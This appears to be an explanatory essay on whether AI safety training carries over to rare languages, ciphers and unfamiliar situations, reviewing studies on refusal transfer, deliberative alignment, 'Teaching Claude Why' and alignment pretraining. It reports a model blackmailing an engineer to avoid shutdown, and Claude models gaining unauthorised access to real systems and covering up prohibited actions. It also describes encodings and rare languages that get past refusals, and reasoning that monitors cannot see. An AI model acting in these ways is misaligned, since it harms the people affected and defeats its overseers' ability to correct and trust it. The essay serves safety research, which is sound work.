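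Ivanova found that harmful and harmless requests overlap in the rarest languages, while Aziz and colleagues found that they remain distinguishable. Both results can hold because the measures differ. Ivanova's depends on how tightly each kind of request clusters, while the one Aziz and colleagues used depends only on how requests rank along a single well-chosen line. Two loosely clustered groups can overlap heavily along most lines and still differ clearly along one. The studies also used different languages and model sizes, and Bashkir and Tajik may be harder for Qwen than Khmer is for the models Aziz and colleagues studied.

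### What predicts transfer

The best predictor so far of how well English safety training carries over to another language is how similarly the model represents that language and English. Li and colleagues measured this with 200 prompts that exist in all 17 languages. For each prompt in a language such as Spanish, they found the English prompt with the most similar internal representation and checked whether it was the translation. The share of correct matches in a language correlated at 0.73 with how much English training reduced toxicity in that language, so the measure accounts for about half of the variation (0.73² ≈ 0.53).

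Transfer was strongest for Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish, Dutch and Swedish. It was weakest for Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four with the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. Pretraining frequency seems to matter for safe behaviour as well as for skill. This is probably because a model needs enough text in a language to connect that language's words with the ideas it has learned in English. Similarity to English probably helps too, and the two effects are hard to separate with only 17 languages.

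The separation between harmful and harmless requests similarly predicts refusals. On Ivanova's measure, where 1 means perfectly distinct clusters and 0 means heavy overlap, English scored 0.36, Belarusian 0.17, Yoruba 0.09, Tajik 0.07 and Bashkir 0.05. Qwen's refusal rates for harmful requests followed the same order, except that Tajik and Bashkir were swapped. Five languages are too few for much confidence, but both measures take little compute, and a developer could use them to decide which untested languages to examine first.

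These predictors change the argument about coverage. If safe behaviour spreads through shared representations, a model can behave safely in a language that was absent from alignment training, provided that it represents that language much as it represents English. The third premise then fails for Dutch and Swedish, and probably for most languages with plenty of text, but holds for languages that the model processes partly separately from English or understands only roughly.

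Nobody has applied these measures to a wide range of encodings. English in a cipher has the same meaning as ordinary English, but a model may not represent the two in the same way until it has decoded the cipher. If the model writes out the decoded message in its chain of thought, it is then working from ordinary English, and its usual safe behaviour is more likely to apply. The way a model reads an encoding may therefore matter as much as how well it reads it, but this is conjecture.

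### Wider training

Developers can also weaken the second premise by training on more languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) trains Llama models to refuse harmful requests in 12 European languages and provides a matching test set. Claude models score nearly equally in seven languages, which could be due to similar training or to good transfer between languages, but Anthropic does not say which.

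Safety training in more languages shrinks the gap but may not close it. The training only needs to cover the languages a model understands, perhaps a few hundred of the world's 7,000, and machine translation makes the data easy to produce. But translation is usually worst in the languages with the least text, and safe behaviour also spreads least to those languages.

Software can convert any amount of alignment data into a known cipher without errors, so developers can easily cover the encodings they think of. But they cannot list every encoding a model might be able to read, so they depend on safe behaviour transferring to the rest. Training models on the reasons for safe behaviour, as well as on examples, is one way to improve this transfer.

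### Whether the unsafe answers are any use

Another objection is that a model too weak in a language to refuse harmful requests is also too weak to give useful help with them. Some evidence supports this. Vij and colleagues found more meaningless and invented answers in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili than in other languages. When asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's parent, one model replied incomprehensibly, then switched to English and discussed the actress Reese Witherspoon's birthplace.

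Refusal rates don't measure whether answers make sense. Ivanova's test counts every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, so the 92% for Tajik could include a good deal of nonsense. Aziz and colleagues also gave their models a multiple-choice knowledge test in four of the six rarest languages. Qwen scored 26 to 28%, Gemma 23 to 29% and Llama 25 to 35%, where guessing would score about 25%. Models that score this low could hardly give expert help in these languages. They may understand more than the scores suggest, though. Gemma refused 86% of harmful requests in Swahili and only 1% of harmless ones, which it could not have done by guessing.

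The objection is therefore probably right about the rarest languages, as assumed in the invented figures for *U* × *F*. It is weaker for languages that are moderately common in training data. Qwen failed to refuse a quarter of harmful requests in Belarusian, and in the joint test some answers in Telugu, Malay and other languages began with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions. The objection also becomes weaker as models improve, because Claude Fable 5.1 may answer most questions correctly in a language where a 7-billion-parameter model can only guess.

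Ivanova points out that people who speak the least-resourced languages may also get weaker protection from the models they use. A poor answer can harm them even if it would not help somebody planning a crime.

None of these studies measured both *U* and *F*, so the predicted peak in *U* × *F* at middling frequency remains untested. Refusals fall steadily as languages get rarer, but this is expected with or without a peak, because *F* rises in both cases. To test for a peak, researchers would also have to measure understanding in each language, for example with harmless questions as difficult as the harmful ones, and check whether the model answers competently when it fails to refuse. They would need to do this for a current model, in languages ranging from very common to very rare.

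## Training methods that extend the reach of alignment

Developers can add training examples for each language, encoding or situation in which a model behaves badly, but covering every combination of 200 languages, 20 encodings and 5 kinds of situation would require 200 × 20 × 5 = 20,000 sets of examples. If safe behaviour learned in one language also applied in every encoding and situation, and the same were true of behaviour learned in one encoding or one kind of situation, 200 + 20 + 5 = 225 sets would be enough.

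Researchers have therefore looked for training methods that improve behaviour in cases the training did not include. Most of their evidence concerns new kinds of situation, such as a model carrying out tasks on its own instead of answering questions. Much less of it concerns new languages and encodings.

### Fixing known failures

Fixing alignment failures one at a time now takes little compute. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten such failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent took one failure, searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and used the scores on safety benchmarks to improve the method.

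The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The best methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

This is transfer within one kind of failure, for example from one test of deception to another. The agents also need a benchmark to improve on, so they can't repair a weakness that nobody has noticed.

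Developers usually teach a model to refuse by training it on many harmful requests paired with refusals. According to *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, this leads models to rely on superficial features of the requests, so they refuse less reliably when a request takes an unfamiliar form. But when the researchers sampled several answers to the same request and kept the best one, safety improved with the number of answers. The paper concludes that the models already have the knowledge they need, but that refusal training does not reliably bring it out.

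That conclusion is plausible, but sampling many answers can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. A model that refuses 30% of all requests at random will refuse at least once in eight attempts 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94). To rule this out, researchers have to check that the model refuses harmless requests less often than harmful ones. In Yoruba, Qwen refused harmless requests nearly as often.

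### Teaching the rules

In December 2024, OpenAI described a method that gives models the safety rules themselves. Developers had long used written rules to rate a model's answers or to choose between them, but the model never saw the rules and had to infer them from the examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) sets out the new method, which OpenAI used for o1 and its other early reasoning models:

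1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it requests together with the relevant safety rules, and have it write a chain of thought that refers to the rules before it answers.
3. Use another model that knows the rules to discard poor examples.
4. Remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what is left, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
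5. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a model with access to the rules scores the answers.

If a model works out what a request means and then recalls the relevant rule, the form of the request should matter less. OpenAI gives an example in which o1 receives a harmful request in rot-13, decodes it in its chain of thought, finds that the rules forbid helping and refuses. This fits that expectation, but it is one example that OpenAI selected, and it uses the cipher that is most common online. OpenAI also reports that the method generalised strongly to safety scenarios outside the training data, though its announcement gives no figures for languages or encodings.

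Reasoning about rules could create a language gap of its own. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* argues that if a model reasons in the language of the prompt but its safety training contains only English reasoning, it has to apply the rules in a language in which it has never practised doing so. Translating the chains of thought used in training would close this gap. The post presents this as an interpretation, not a proof. The gap should matter most for models trained to reason in the user's language. Many models reason mostly in English whatever the language of the prompt, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos showed in their Greek tests, so these models are more likely to have trouble understanding the request.

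The method also relies on reasoning that the model writes down, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model might apply safety rules just as well in unwritten reasoning, but developers would find it harder to check whether it had.

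Zvi Mowshowitz makes a broader objection in *On Deliberative Alignment*. He considers the method excellent for teaching a model which rules to follow, but would be alarmed if a developer made it the main alignment strategy, because he doesn't think avoiding technical breaches of written rules will keep more capable models safe. This objection has less force for unfamiliar languages, since the rules against helping with a crime are the same in Khmer as in English. It matters more in situations the rule writers did not foresee, where a model needs some idea of what the rules are for.

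### Teaching the reasons

In a set of fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 worked as an agent with access to tools such as email, and sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that this happened mainly because nearly all of the model's training in harmless behaviour consisted of conversations without tools, which was not enough to teach it how to behave when it had them.

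They suggest that in such gaps a model falls back on what its pretraining text makes likely, so it treats the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and acts as AIs in stories often do. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 generated transcripts of dilemmas like those in the tests. In these transcripts, the AI has an unethical way to reach its goal and does not use it. In a later version, the AI also explains its values and reasoning. Finally, the researchers replaced the dilemmas with conversations in which a user faces an ethical problem and asks for advice. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved afterwards, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

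| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with safe actions | About 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with safe actions and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. In these conversations the AI only gives advice and has no tools and nothing at stake, so the model is very unlikely to have copied its behaviour on the test directly from them.

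The quality of the advice mattered more than its subject. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly lower than with no added data.

Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits of other situations, while the model trained on advice had the best overall misbehaviour score in those audits. The same thing happened in a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4 because the two models differ in other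 ways too. Training on a test can therefore make its score useless as a warning of misbehaviour in other situations.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on documents instead of conversations. After pretraining a model and before teaching it to hold conversations, they trained it on generated texts about the constitution and fictional stories in which AIs behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described only a difficult conversation handled with patience. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

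One result suggests that even superficial variety helps. The researchers took training conversations with harmful requests, added descriptions of tools the model had no reason to use, and varied the instructions before each request. The requests stayed the same, but the model improved faster on the dilemmas. Training on several languages may help for a similar reason, by making it harder for a model to tie its behaviour to one format.

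These experiments show that safe behaviour can spread from advice to action, but none of them varied the language or encoding, so they do not show whether it also spreads from English to a language such as Tajik. The researchers also tested a limited set of scenarios, almost entirely on models that were no longer Anthropic's strongest, and they do not fully understand why the documents work.

### Why the gaps keep appearing

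Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team was much less optimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up prohibited actions.

Lindsey's assessment is consistent with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, whose first attempt generalized poorly. He describes what usually happens, while they looked for the data that transferred best and discarded the rest. But his assessment is evidence against treating their best result as typical, particularly since Anthropic had been using these methods in its released models since Opus 4.5.

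Events in the summer of 2026 suggest the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had internet access because of a mistake in the set-up, and Anthropic had deliberately switched off their cybersecurity safeguards for the tests. In a fourth case, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

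Anthropic blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both alignment problems in the system cards, or release reports, of earlier models. So Anthropic knew of these weaknesses in general terms but had not trained them away in every situation where they could matter.

### Changing the pretraining text

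If a model falls back on its pretraining wherever alignment training doesn't reach, a developer could also change the pretraining. This should work if Anthropic's persona selection model is right. According to that theory, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, and later training mainly selects and refines one of them, the assistant. The assistant's behavior would then depend partly on how the pretraining text portrays AIs.

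In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. The first version was trained on ordinary text. For the second, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the web text. For the other two, they added about 1% of generated documents to the ordinary text, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries. The documents for one version showed AIs choosing well in high-stakes situations, and those for the other showed AIs choosing badly.

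To measure the effect, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions that each give an AI a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own goals. Most questions came from articles about AI safety. The generated documents described situations similar to the ones in these questions, with about 2,800 aligned documents for each question. The other questions came from a textbook, and no documents were generated for them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any alignment training.

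| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from the textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% added about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| 1% added about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had by far the largest effect, and the effect was just as strong on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents. The models were therefore not simply recalling the right choice for each situation. But the textbook questions share their format and many of their themes with the other questions, so they are a fairly easy test of transfer.

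The evidence that stories about bad AIs make models worse is much weaker. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so scores of 45% and 51% show little overall preference. Adding documents about misaligned AIs made no difference on the textbook questions. Removing the discussion of AI provides better evidence, because it lowered both scores by at least 14 points.

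### What survives later training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same alignment training, using over 2 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers. When the prompt also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained earlier on text about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained earlier on ordinary text.

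That gap is large, but the alignment training was a weak baseline. Only about 7% of the conversations concerned safety, and those mostly dealt with toxic language and requests for dangerous help, whereas the questions were about deception and the pursuit of power. The researchers did not try deliberative alignment or reinforcement learning on reasoning. Better-targeted alignment training might remove much of the gap.

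The model that had read about misaligned AIs ended up better aligned than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that frequent examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. They cite earlier findings that including some toxic text in pretraining makes models safer, because the models learn to represent what they should avoid. Removing every mention of bad behaviour also removes the explanations of why it is bad.

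The timing of the documents mattered at least as much as their number. The model trained on them throughout pretraining, about 5.5 billion tokens in total, chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time after alignment training. Another model, trained on only 500 million tokens of them at the end of pretraining, did so 15.2% of the time. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the 2-point difference means little. A developer could therefore add such documents to an existing model with little additional training. The result also fits the finding that small models lose what they learned from rare examples when they are trained further on other text, although nobody has tested whether the same process is at work here.

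The aligned documents lowered average scores on seven tests of ability from 49% to between 45% and 47%. They did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general.

Another objection is that the questions measure only how a model expects an AI assistant to act when given two explicit options, not what a capable agent would do if it worked out for itself that gaining power would help it reach its goals. Training on text about well-behaved AIs may change that expectation without changing how an agent reasons about power. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are simple and that their models are too weak for realistic tests of agents.

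Anthropic has combined this approach with teaching the rules. In a method called model spec midtraining, a model first learns from the document that describes how it should behave, and alignment training then generalises better.

Developers can also change pretraining text to limit what a model knows. Tice and colleagues cite experiments in which removing documents on a technical subject left models deeply ignorant of it. In another Anthropic project, *Modular Pretraining*, the model stores knowledge with both helpful and harmful uses in separate modules, which the developer can switch off. These methods work even if safe behaviour doesn't generalise, because a model without the dangerous knowledge can't reveal it in any language or cipher. They don't prevent deception or blackmail, which require no special knowledge.

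### What each approach assumes about frequency

The idea that models fall back on pretraining can be put into a simple formula. Let *w* be the share of cases of some kind in which alignment training determines what the model does. Let *a* be the rate of misbehaviour in those cases, and *p* the rate when the model falls back on pretraining. The overall rate is then

*w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *p*.

In this table, *a* is 1% and the values of *w* are invented. The values of *p* are two of the rates that Tice and colleagues measured before alignment training.

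| | Familiar situation (*w* = 0.9) | Unfamiliar situation (*w* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining (*p* = 45%) | 5.4% | 36.2% |
| Text about aligned AIs added (*p* = 9%) | 1.8% | 7.4% |

Adding examples of one unfamiliar situation raises *w* in that situation, perhaps from 0.2 to 0.9, but leaves it low elsewhere. This approach assumes that safe behaviour, like skill, depends on how often each situation appears in training. Training on test-like dilemmas has a narrow effect, which supports that assumption, but training to reduce toxicity in English also reduces it in other languages, which counts against it.

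Teaching rules and reasons is meant to raise *w* in many situations at once. With ordinary pretraining, raising *w* from 0.2 to 0.6 would reduce misbehaviour from 36.2% to 18.6%. If a model can apply a principle it has learned wherever it understands the situation, the frequency of the particular case should hardly matter. Models may not generalise this way, since GPT-4 could decode the shift cipher rot-13 but not apply the same rule with a shift of 12. A principle may also be insufficient in a language that the model handles poorly. In Amharic, Qwen often answered harmful requests even after a classifier had recognised them and strengthened Qwen's refusal signal.

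Changing the pretraining text lowers *p*, and so helps most where *w* is low. This method assumes that frequency shapes behaviour, and makes good conduct more common in the text that a model falls back on. However, Tice and colleagues trained their models in English, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* found that a model's internal representation of its role as an assistant varies with how common a language is online. English stories about well-behaved AIs might therefore help least when a model answers in Yoruba or Khmer. Developers could test this with little compute by adding the documents in English at the end of pretraining and asking the model the same questions in other languages.
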